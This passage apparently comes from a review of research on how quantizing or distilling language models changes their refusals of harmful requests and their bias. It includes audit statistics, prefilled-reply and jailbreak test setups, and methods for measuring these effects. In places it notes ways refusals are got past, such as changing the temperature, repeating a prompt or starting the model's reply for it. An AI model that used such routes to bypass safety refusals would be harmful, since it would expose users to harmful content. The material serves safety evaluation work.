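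Prasad and Pal tested six temperatures from 0 to 1 and consider high temperature a larger risk than quantization. In vulnerable models, it made decisions much less stable, with the rate of changed decisions reaching 53.0% at a temperature of 1. The average attack success rate sometimes changed only modestly. That average can hide a real danger, because a user can repeat a prompt. If a harmful prompt works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is

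$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

A test with one reply per prompt would therefore understate the risk. Quantization and high temperature did not generally worsen each other's effects. A lower temperature isn't always safer. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a model's refusal.

The other setting is the precision of the key-value cache. Storing the cache at 4 bits instead of 16 would save about 3 GB of memory in a 32,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, which is a strong incentive to do so on a phone.

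Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights at 16 bits and quantized only the key-value (KV) cache. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts. For each setting, they measured the percentage of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. If the original refuses 500 harmful prompts and the model with the quantized cache complies with 76 of them, that percentage is 15.2%.

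Mistral-7B showed this loss with a 4-bit cache, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so a developer would easily notice the damage. Llama 3.1 showed the reverse of Mistral's pattern at 3 bits, losing only 1.7% of its refusals although its perplexity rose to 31. A developer who checks only perplexity could therefore overlook a loss of safety or suspect one that has not happened.

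The models also lost most of their refusals at very different precisions. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, while Gemma 2 9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. Larger models generally kept more of their refusals at lower precisions, but even Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% at 2 bits.

This measure counts lost refusals but not new ones, so it could exaggerate a change that goes both ways. At very low precision, both kinds of error did increase. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B mostly lost the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, and its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

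Two caches with the same number of bits can affect refusals very differently. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B with an 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM, a program for running models on servers. The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one common format, which has only two bits for the fraction and so can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 between 1 and 2. A format with one more fraction bit reduced the loss to 7.1%, and evenly spaced 8-bit values reduced it to 0.2% in a simulation. Phone software may use other formats, so a developer has to test the cache setting together with the build.

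### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Passing a safety test is evidence only about the behaviour the test measures, and many tests concentrate on refusal. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) added open-ended questions that let a model bring up a stereotype without asking for one. In one question, a landlord has several tenants who are late with the rent, some students and some middle-aged. The test has 320 questions in eight languages and covers 13 social categories.

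The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, tested at four precisions from 16 bits to about 1 bit per weight. The table shows the results without step-by-step reasoning. In the multiple-choice test, the question doesn't give enough information to choose a group, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

| Bits per weight | 16 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
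| Harmless requests refused | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotyped open answers, independent judge | not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotyped open answers, judge from the Qwen family | not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

The refusal and multiple-choice results hardly changed, even at 1.1 bits. A developer who used only the standard tests would have missed the stereotypes that the independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found in about a quarter of the open-ended answers at every precision it rated.

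Whether quantization caused these stereotypes is much less clear. Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the original 16-bit model, which may have given just as many stereotyped answers. The trend among the quantized builds also depends on the judge. Between 5.2 and 1.1 bits, the rate nearly doubled in the Qwen judge's ratings but was roughly flat in the independent judge's. The independent judge is probably more reliable. On a smaller set of 160 answers, its ratings matched those of another independent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85% of the time, while the Qwen judge's ratings were uncorrelated with both.

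A different test, in which a model continues a biased text, gives better evidence of a trend. It shares no questions with the first. As precision fell from 5.2 to 2.8 bits, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% according to the independent judge and from 3.5% to 21.9% according to the Qwen judge. It rose further at about 1 bit, but that model differed from the others in more than how heavily it was rounded. For five smaller model families, the differences between 8-bit and 2-bit builds were too small to tell from chance. Ferrara therefore treats the increase with compression as provisional. The paper has no open-ended results for the original models, so its statement that quantized models reach users "measurably more biased" goes further than the data.

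The stereotypes were mostly moderate. Another rating covered the 48 answers from the 1.1-bit build that the Qwen judge had flagged, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 4 (a biased generalisation stated as fact). They averaged 1.83, with 33 scoring at least 2 and none reaching 4. Ten scored 0, so about a fifth of the flagged answers were false alarms.

Letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate for Qwen, as scored by the Qwen judge, but made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B. On a small device, reasoning would also add seconds to the response time.

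Ferrara's article and paper disagree about how precision labels mislead. According to the article, labels understate a model's compression by a factor of 3 to 14. According to the paper, they overstate it, because the mixed-precision Qwen builds have 11 to 40% more bits per weight than their labels indicate. The "2-bit" build, for example, has 2.8 bits per weight. The article probably confuses the labeling error with the compression itself, since the paper gives 3 to 14 as the factor by which quantization often shrinks the weights. A developer who goes by the label could wrongly take a good result for the "2-bit" build as evidence that true 2-bit storage is safe.

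### Changes that cancel out in the average

A model's overall rate of bias can stay the same after quantization even if many individual answers change. If 105 of 1,000 answers change from biased to unbiased and another 105 change from unbiased to biased, the rate stays the same even though 21% of the answers have changed.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with five quantized builds of each, using 13 bias tests and 5.1 million answers in total. In one test with multi-turn conversations, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, even where average bias did not change significantly.

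Average bias changed significantly in 11.4% of comparisons, after correction for the large number of tests. Some of these changes increased bias and others reduced it, with no overall tendency either way. 4-bit quantization changed four to six times as many answers as 8-bit quantization. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Quantization mostly changed answers that the original model was unsure of. In several tests, 10 to 21% of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with less than 2% of the most certain ones in most tests. Similarly, in image classifiers, rounding mainly changes answers that scored only slightly higher than the next-best option.

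Quantization can also affect social groups differently. Hua and colleagues report that bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Chance probably contributed to these figures, since they are the extremes among many combinations of group, model and build. The ratings of open-ended answers are also uncertain because they come from Llama Guard 3, which often mistook harmless answers for harmful ones in two of the four open-ended tests. Still, bias can worsen for one group even if the average over all groups doesn't, so a developer whose app mainly serves one group should test for that group.

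At 3 bits, the changes towards and away from bias may no longer cancel out. Ferrara cites an experiment in which 3-bit quantization turned 6 to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers into stereotyped ones. The three models tested also chose "unknown" 17.4% less often, which suggests a real shift towards bias. At 4 bits, 2.5 to 5.6% of the unbiased answers became stereotyped, while perplexity rose by less than 3%. Some biased answers may have become unbiased at the same time, so the 4-bit figures don't show that the models became more biased overall.

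### Languages other than English

Most audits of refusal use English prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five quantization methods, including GPTQ and AWQ. Quantization reduced safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Methods that calculate activation scales while the model runs were more stable than those that set them beforehand.

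A plausible reason for the gap is that developers do less safety training in these languages, so the original model refuses less firmly and rounding can more easily change its decision. Similarly, the compressed Llama Guard matched its original in English but did worse in French and German. An on-device assistant therefore needs safety tests in every language it supports.

The results on bias are less consistent. Al Hakim and colleagues report mixed figures, although they conclude that quantization consistently makes models less fair. One English test gives higher scores to models that write sensibly without preferring stereotypes. On that test, all five quantized builds of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.6 to 1.9 points higher than the original, and the scores of the Llama 3.1 8B builds changed by less than half a point. On a French stereotype test, the scores of 12 of the 15 builds changed by less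 than one point.

In Ferrara's open-ended test, the share of answers the independent judge rated as stereotyped rose with compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but stayed flat in English and German. The questions differed between languages, but builds can be compared fairly within each language. Each language had only about 40 of the 320 questions, so a rise in any one of them is weak evidence.

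### Results at 8, 4 and fewer bits

The table puts the studies side by side. It leaves out the single phishing example.

| Study | Models | Quantization | Measure | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6, with 1 to 7 billion parameters | GGUF at 2 to 8 bits; AWQ and GPTQ at 4 | Refusal | Much lower in most AWQ and GPTQ builds; little change in GGUF at 4 bits or more |
| Prasad and Pal | 9 from six families | GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 | Attack success | Same or lower in seven at 4 bits; much higher in one |
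| Kharinaev and colleagues | 66 builds, including Llama and Mistral | Several methods, including 2 and 4 bits | Safety of replies | Depends on model and method |
| *MOMAT* | 2, with 7 and 13 billion | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | Attack success | Slightly higher in the smaller, slightly lower in the larger |
| Park, Kim and Lee | Several sizes | GGUF, including 2 bits | Continuing a compliant reply | Failures at 2 bits mainly in the smallest |
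| Xu and colleagues | 11, with 3.8 to 72 billion | Key-value cache only | Refusals lost | Large losses, starting anywhere from 6 to 2 bits |
| Ferrara | 2 large models and 5 smaller families | 8 bits to about 1 | Refusal and stereotypes | Refusal unchanged; trend in stereotypes unclear |
| Hua and colleagues | 10, with 0.5 to 14 billion | 8 and 4 bits, several methods | 13 bias tests | Both directions, centred on zero |
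| Al Hakim and colleagues | 3, with 7 to 8 billion | Five methods | Safety in three languages, bias in five | Less safe, especially outside English; bias mixed |

Storing weights at 8 bits seems fairly safe for refusal, since the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.6 points in any of Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF builds. An 8-bit cache needs separate testing because Qwen2.5-7B showed losses with one. Storing weights at 2 or 3 bits is clearly riskier, although Ferrara's 27-billion-parameter model kept its refusals even at 1.1 bits.

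The studies disagree most at 4 bits, a common precision for models on phones. Results range from a 68-point drop in refusal to a slight improvement, and Kaya found shifts in both directions among three small models. Even among models quantized with the same method, AWQ, about one in nine became seriously less safe in Prasad and Pal's study, but at least three of five did in Kadadekar's. A developer who has tested a particular 4-bit build only on ordinary prompts has little basis for judging which of these rates to expect.

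## Why audits of quantized models disagree

Audits of 4-bit builds can disagree for three reasons. Their measurements may be too noisy to separate small effects from chance. Some models may be generally weak, so that any disturbance of their weights makes them refuse less. Or the effect may depend on the specific rounding error in each build, so two 4-bit builds of the same model could behave differently. Kaya designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart, using the chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

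### Labels that change while the rate stays the same

Kaya first measured how much the results change when quantization barely changes the model. Each tested model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and a judge model labelled the continuation. The tested models always generated their most likely next token. In a check on two of the original models, repeated runs of the same model produced identical text.

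The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals. They still worded most of their replies differently, and many labels changed.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies identical to the original's, 8 bits | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Labels that changed, 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Change in the rate of harmful replies, 8 bits (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
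| Labels that changed, 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

Chance could explain all three changes in the 8-bit rates. According to Kaya, many of these replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny difference in scores can change one early token, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. The labels change in both directions, so the rate stays about the same.

Random sampling has a similar effect. Two sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%. A single prompt that only the 4-bit build answers, like the phishing request to Qwen2.5-1.5B, is therefore very weak evidence that quantization weakened refusal.

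### Paired tests and an 8-bit comparison

A paired test gives both models the same prompts and looks only at those where the labels differ. If quantization has no net effect, each changed label is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, 68 labels changed to harmful and 33 changed to harmless, so the rate of harmful replies rose by

$$\frac{68-33}{562} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

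In 101 coin tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of about 10. The observed difference of 35 is 3.5 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A test that treated the two sets of replies as coming from unrelated prompts would count the differences between prompts as noise and put the rise at only 2.6 standard deviations.

The 8-bit build shows how much a nearly harmless change moves the results. If a developer makes the 8-bit and 4-bit builds with the same software, the 8-bit build also helps reveal other conversion problems, such as a wrong prompt format, which would probably affect both builds alike.

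An 8-bit build is not always a neutral comparison, though. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight chat models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. At 8 bits, the largest model's refusal rate on harmful requests was about 10 percentage points higher than the original's. Their 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds activations as well as weights, which makes a reply depend on the other prompts in its batch. Shuffling the prompts changed 35 of that model's 520 refusal labels at 8 bits, but only one at 16 bits. Kaya's builds round only the weights, which should avoid this problem.

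The number of prompts limits what an audit can detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for paired tests. With $n$ prompts, of which a share $d$ get different labels from the two models, the smallest change that an audit can reliably detect is at most about

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. Kadadekar's refusal test probably had 220 prompts. If 10% of the labels differed, it could detect changes of about 6 points. The losses of 12 to 68 points in the AWQ and GPTQ builds are well above that, but the test couldn't distinguish the changes of up to 2.7 points in the Q4_K_M builds from zero. If 10% of the labels also differed for *MOMAT*'s smaller model, reliably detecting its rise of 4.4 points would take about 400 prompts,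 and its rise of 3.0 points about 870.

### Graders that make different errors at different precisions

More prompts don't help if the grader itself responds to quantization. Suppose a model truly refuses a share $\pi$ of requests. The grader recognises a share $s$ of the refusals and correctly passes over a share $c$ of the other replies. The measured refusal rate is then

$$m = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

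Suppose the original model and its quantized build both refuse 60% of requests, and the grader correctly classifies 95% of the other replies. If it recognises 90% of the original's refusals, it reports a refusal rate of 56%. If the build words its refusals differently and the grader recognises only 80% of them, the reported rate is 50%. The audit then shows a 6-point drop even though the true refusal rate didn't change. Abbas and colleagues show that grader error rates that are the same at both precisions can shrink a real difference but can't create or reverse one, provided the grader is better than chance.

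Searches for refusal phrases are especially prone to this error, because quantization can change a model's wording, as it did in Kadadekar's most dangerous builds. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, one common phrase list missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe. Using a corrected list, the researchers measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. After they adjusted the result with labels from two human annotators, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful replies rose by 2.6 points.

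Even the adjusted figures are uncertain. The annotators labelled only 100 replies and often disagreed. The adjustment also assumes that, among replies with the same automatic label, the grader makes errors at the same rate at both precisions. A difference of 2.6 points would erase the rise in harmful replies, and the sample is far too small to rule that out.

The scoring method can matter even more in multiple-choice tests. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B the same 2,000 questions at 16 and 4 bits. Accuracy was 9.8 points higher at 4 bits when they compared the average probability of the words in each answer, but 13.6 points lower when the model had to choose a letter. Part of the reason is that 4-bit quantization changed how often all eight models tested chose the first option. Bias audits that use multiple-choice questions could disagree for the same reason.

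### Two shifts in opposite directions

Measurement noise doesn't explain all of Kaya's results. When given the start of a compliant reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original model. The other two models showed no significant change.

In a second setting, the models received 400 held-out jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B changed most, with its 4-bit build complying with 34.8% of the prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Its 8-bit build showed no significant change. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate fell by 2.3 points and Qwen3-4B's rose by 3.8, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

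The 4-bit Llama did not become better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original. Its refusal of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The jailbreak-style comparison used only 210 prompts and was not in the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction and refused 12.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests instead of 21.0%.

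Audits of the same file can therefore reach different conclusions if they use different prompts. With only the first setting, an audit would have found Llama-3.2-3B unchanged and Qwen2.5-3B less safe. With only jailbreak prompts, it would have found Llama-3.2-3B more cautious and Qwen2.5-3B about the same.

### Is a quantized model simply a weaker one?

In Kaya's tests, the builds that lost the most general ability did not consistently show the largest shifts in refusal. Kaya measured ability by how well each build predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, caused the largest loss of ability in all three models, yet it barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies in the first setting. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability of the three at 4 bits but had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. Kaya did not test practical tasks,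 which might have shown a closer link.

Some evidence suggests that the same inputs tend to cause large errors under different quantization methods. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that their errors were strongly correlated across inputs, at 0.82 on average. But the size of an error does not determine whether the model becomes more or less willing to refuse.

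General damage is a more plausible explanation at 2 bits. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) distinguishes a gradual loss of precision, in which the model still computes in the same way, from a breakdown of the computation. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B both complied with harmful requests and refused most safe ones, which would fit a breakdown. Audits at 4 and 2 bits may therefore measure different problems.

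### Shuffling, reversing and scaling the rounding error

A model could also have a natural lean, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes its refusals the same way. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error $E$ for every quantized weight and built new versions of the model with altered errors. Earlier, rounding four example weights gave errors of 0, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.04. The same numbers illustrate the controls:

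- Shuffling puts the errors on different weights in the same group, for example −0.04, 0, −0.02 and 0.03.
- Replacing swaps them for random noise of the same overall size.
- Reversing changes their signs, to 0, 0.02, −0.03 and 0.04.
- Scaling halves or doubles them.

If only the size of the error matters, the shuffled, random and reversed errors should shift refusal in the same direction as the real error. If the pattern of the error matters, the shuffled and random errors should have no consistent effect, and the reversed error should shift refusal in the opposite direction.

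Kaya ran the full set of controls only for the two combinations of model and setting with a clear shift. Kaya also ran four of the controls on Qwen3-4B with a reply already begun, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies for the two clear shifts, in percentage points relative to the original.

| Error in the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
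|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of these six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random versions of the error shifted refusal by close to zero on average, and none shifted it as much as the real error did. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and larger errors produced larger shifts. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend mainly on the pattern of rounding. The half-size version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often than the original, but it predicted text almost as well, so developers who test only perplexity would probably miss the change.

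The average effect of random errors was near zero, but individual errors still had sizeable effects, ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. A typical error may therefore still do harm, and the direction of its effect is hard to predict. A real build is like one draw from this range, and everyone who downloads the file gets the same draw.

Results from other quantization methods support this reading. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format, produced no significant shift in either model. The number of bits doesn't explain the lack of a shift under Q4_K_M, because another Qwen2.5-3B build with the same 5.0 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points.

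The experiment is limited to three small models, and its six random versions give only a rough idea of what such errors can do. The three shuffled versions of Llama-3.2-3B averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so the model may be slightly biased in that direction after all. The jailbreak effect first appeared in 200 development prompts and influenced the choice of the main test, although the 400 test prompts were new. The models always generated the most likely token, whereas chat apps usually sample, and Kaya cut replies off after 128 tokens.

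The labels are another weakness. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled 400 pairs of replies side by side, without knowing which model had written which. Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 19.4 points by Kaya's labels (95% interval 6 to 33), compared with 6.2 by the judge model's. Most of the disagreement concerned replies that the length limit had cut off just as they began to comply. The direction of the shift therefore seems fairly secure, but not its size. Only judge models labelled the jailbreak replies.

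### The refusal direction

The refusal direction might seem a good place to look for the cause of these shifts. Researchers usually find it by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. A reply's position along this direction is its projection:

$$p = r \cdot h$$

where $r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the model's internal state just before it writes. A higher projection generally goes with refusal.

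The cosine similarities above 0.97 in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds mean that the direction turned by at most 14 degrees. But cosine similarity doesn't measure where prompts fall along that direction. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's projection onto the direction exceeds 2.0. If rounding lowers a harmful prompt's projection from 2.1 to 1.9, the model complies even though the direction hasn't changed. A real model has no such sharp threshold, and later layers can also change the outcome.

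Kaya therefore measured the projections. When a reply had already begun, the 4-bit error lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.80, as expected for a model that complies more, and the reversed error raised it slightly. But one of the random-noise versions lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither made the model significantly more compliant. On jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build's projection fell by 1.42, but its behaviour hardly changed. Across 15 builds, the correlation between projection and compliance was too weak to distinguish from chance.

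For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was slightly stronger, but the doubled error was an exception because it made the model refuse much more often while moving the projection towards compliance. Therefore, neither the refusal direction nor the projection onto it can replace testing the model's replies.

### Decision margins

A more general explanation starts from the decision margin, here the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. A positive margin means refusal. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models and, according to Kaya's summary, concluded that quantization shrinks margins instead of just adding random noise. Their formula relates the margin after quantization, $m'$, to the original margin $m$:

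$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

A value of $c$ below 1 shrinks all margins, and $b$ shifts them all by the same amount. If $c$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0, a margin of 0.3 becomes 0.15 and the model still refuses. Shrinking alone changes no decisions, but it makes them easier for sampling or further rounding errors to change. If $c$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.4, a margin of 0.3 becomes −0.1 and the model complies. Every decision that changes in this case goes from refusal to compliance, so the refusal rate falls.

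Unlike Wu and colleagues, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found in *Sirius-Tiamat* that quantization shifted margins by an offset and did not shrink them. They tested a 421-million-parameter text encoder that chooses between named options in one pass. It doesn't write replies, and much of the test data was synthetic, so the result may not apply to refusal in chat models. But it does show that quantization doesn't always shrink margins.

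Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, report something in between for reward models, which score the quality of replies. Some quantizers did shrink the margins, but including shrinkage and an offset improved predictions in only 17 of 30 cases. Their simpler formula treats quantization as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

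where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half a standard deviation has a 31% chance of changing, and one with a margin of two standard deviations has a 2% chance. The formula predicted too many changes in all 30 cases, but it correctly identified where they would occur. At least 89% of the changed decisions had margins below two standard deviations.

This also helps explain why small models are less stable. In one family of reward models, 25% of the smallest model's decisions had margins this narrow, compared with 7% of the largest model's. The explanation fits Hua and colleagues' finding that quantization mostly changed answers the original model had given with low confidence.

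Random noise can move the overall rate if a model starts near one extreme. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests, and noise changes 10% of its refusals and 10% of its other replies. It loses 90 refusals and gains 10, so the refusal rate falls by 8 points without any bias towards compliance. Shewale and colleagues found that such an imbalance explains why most of the changes in their reward models were for the worse. It probably played little part in Kaya's two shifts, because if it had, random errors would have moved the rates too.

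Ferrara uses margins to explain why refusal might survive compression while stereotypes in open-ended answers increase. Developers train models directly to refuse, which should give refusals wide margins, but they don't train them directly to avoid volunteering stereotypes. Wide margins could explain why Ferrara's 27-billion-parameter model kept its refusals at 1.1 bits. The explanation for stereotypes is less secure, since it is unclear whether they increased at all.

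### Outlier channels in the key-value cache

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, proposes a more specific cause for the key-value cache. Each stored key or value is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. A few outlier channels have much larger ranges than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the outliers determine the step size and make rounding coarser for every channel, just as one large weight does for its whole group.

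Suppose the largest channel has a range of 30 and the channels that matter for refusal have a range of 3. Four bits divide the full range into 15 steps of 2, so the refusal channels cover only one and a half steps and lose most of their detail. With a separate scale for each channel, their steps shrink to 0.2. The average squared rounding error falls by the fraction

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2} = 1 - \frac{3^2}{30^2} = 0.99$$

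where $R$ is the largest range and $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of the refusal channels. If the refusal channels are themselves the outliers, separate scales hardly help.

Xu and colleagues tested this by quantizing one layer's cache at a time and comparing a shared scale with separate scales. In the most sensitive layer of Gemma 2 9B, separate scales preserved all the refusals that were lost with a shared scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, they preserved only about half of the refusals lost, and quantizing the first layer alone eliminated 69% of refusals. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, 12 of the 32 layers each caused a loss of more than 10% of refusals when quantized alone, so damage can build up across the model.

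This account may also explain why perplexity can miss the damage, since refusal depends on a few directions while perplexity reflects the whole representation. If the refusal directions carry a hundredth or a thousandth of the average signal, the same noise affects them 100 to 1,000 times as strongly as the average direction.

The evidence is strongest for models like Gemma, where separate scales clearly help. None of the 11 models falls in the range that Xu and colleagues define for refusal channels that are mainly outliers, so that part of the theory lacks a clear example. Llama 3.1 8B also fits the theory poorly. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale made its losses worse in one test. Xu and colleagues attribute this to damage spread across many layers, but only three of the model's 32 layers exceeded their 10% threshold.

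### Conflicts that remain

These results explain much of the apparent conflict. Audits can find more refusal in one 4-bit build and less in another without either being wrong, because the builds contain different rounding errors. Kaya's results with Q4_K_M also agree with those of Kadadekar, who found little change in refusal for that format. Some small differences between audits are probably noise or grader error. The channel-level account explains how quantizing the cache can make Mistral-7B lose refusals while its perplexity barely changes, but it does not explain losses from quantized weights.

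The largest losses remain unexplained. The 68-point fall in Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B is far larger than any shift in Kaya's builds, and neither label instability nor too few prompts could produce it. Researchers could help separate the effect of rounding from that of the software or prompt format by making an 8-bit build with the same software and by adding the GPTQ error to the full-precision weights as Kaya did.

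Prasad and Pal's results for AWQ also still conflict with Kadadekar's. AWQ chooses its scales using sample inputs, so two developers can produce different files from the same original model. Running both audits' prompts and judges on the same files would show whether the builds or the tests caused the disagreement. Even then, a developer could not predict how a new build would behave. Kaya found that none of bits per weight, the loss in prediction, or the refusal direction reliably indicated which builds would shift.

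## What a distilled model keeps of its teacher's safety behaviour

A quantized build has a single original, so "less safe" can only mean less safe than that model. Distillation is different, because the student is a new or retrained model. Researchers can compare it with three others:

- The teacher, to find out how much of its behaviour the student reproduces.
- The starting model, which is the student before distillation, to find out whether distillation did harm.
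- An equally small model trained without a teacher, to find out whether the teacher made the difference.

These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a student that DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning from its much larger model, R1. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests.

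| Test | Starting model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies and regulations | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests. But on cyberattacks it was three times as safe as its teacher, which would have looked like a success in an audit that compared it only with the teacher. The results can't show whether R1's text or the extra training itself made the student less safe, because they don't include a third model trained without R1.

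Developers usually report only how well the student matches the teacher on a main task. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that this is weak evidence that the student keeps the teacher's calibration, refusal or robustness, because training constrains only the outputs compared with the teacher's, and only on the training inputs. Wang cites tests of distilled code models that kept their ordinary accuracy but lost up to 285% more performance than their teachers under adversarial attack.

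### Refusals weakened by harmless training data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled teacher models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into three smaller chat models from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Some students trained on prompts in the chat format and others on the same prompts as plain text. The researchers tested every student in the chat format. They also trained students on the same data without a teacher.

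The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

| Student and test | Before training | Chat format, no teacher | Chat format, teacher | Plain text, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
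| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Distillation in the chat format made every student 4 to 35 points less safe. Distillation in plain text usually did much less harm. But training without a teacher gave nearly the same result in four of the six rows, so further training on harmless data probably caused most of the damage in those rows. The teacher seems to have added harm only on HarmBench, by 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma.

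Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the chat markers help trigger a learned refusal, and that training the model to comply right after them weakens this effect. To test whether the teacher's or the student's format mattered, they also gave the two models different formats, and the attack success rate rose by at most 2.3 points. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but the harm seems to depend more on whether the two formats match, since Llama's rate on HarmBench rose by 17.6 points even when both models used plain text. A teacher that reads a different format may provide a poor training signal, so the mismatch may protect refusals by making distillation less effective.

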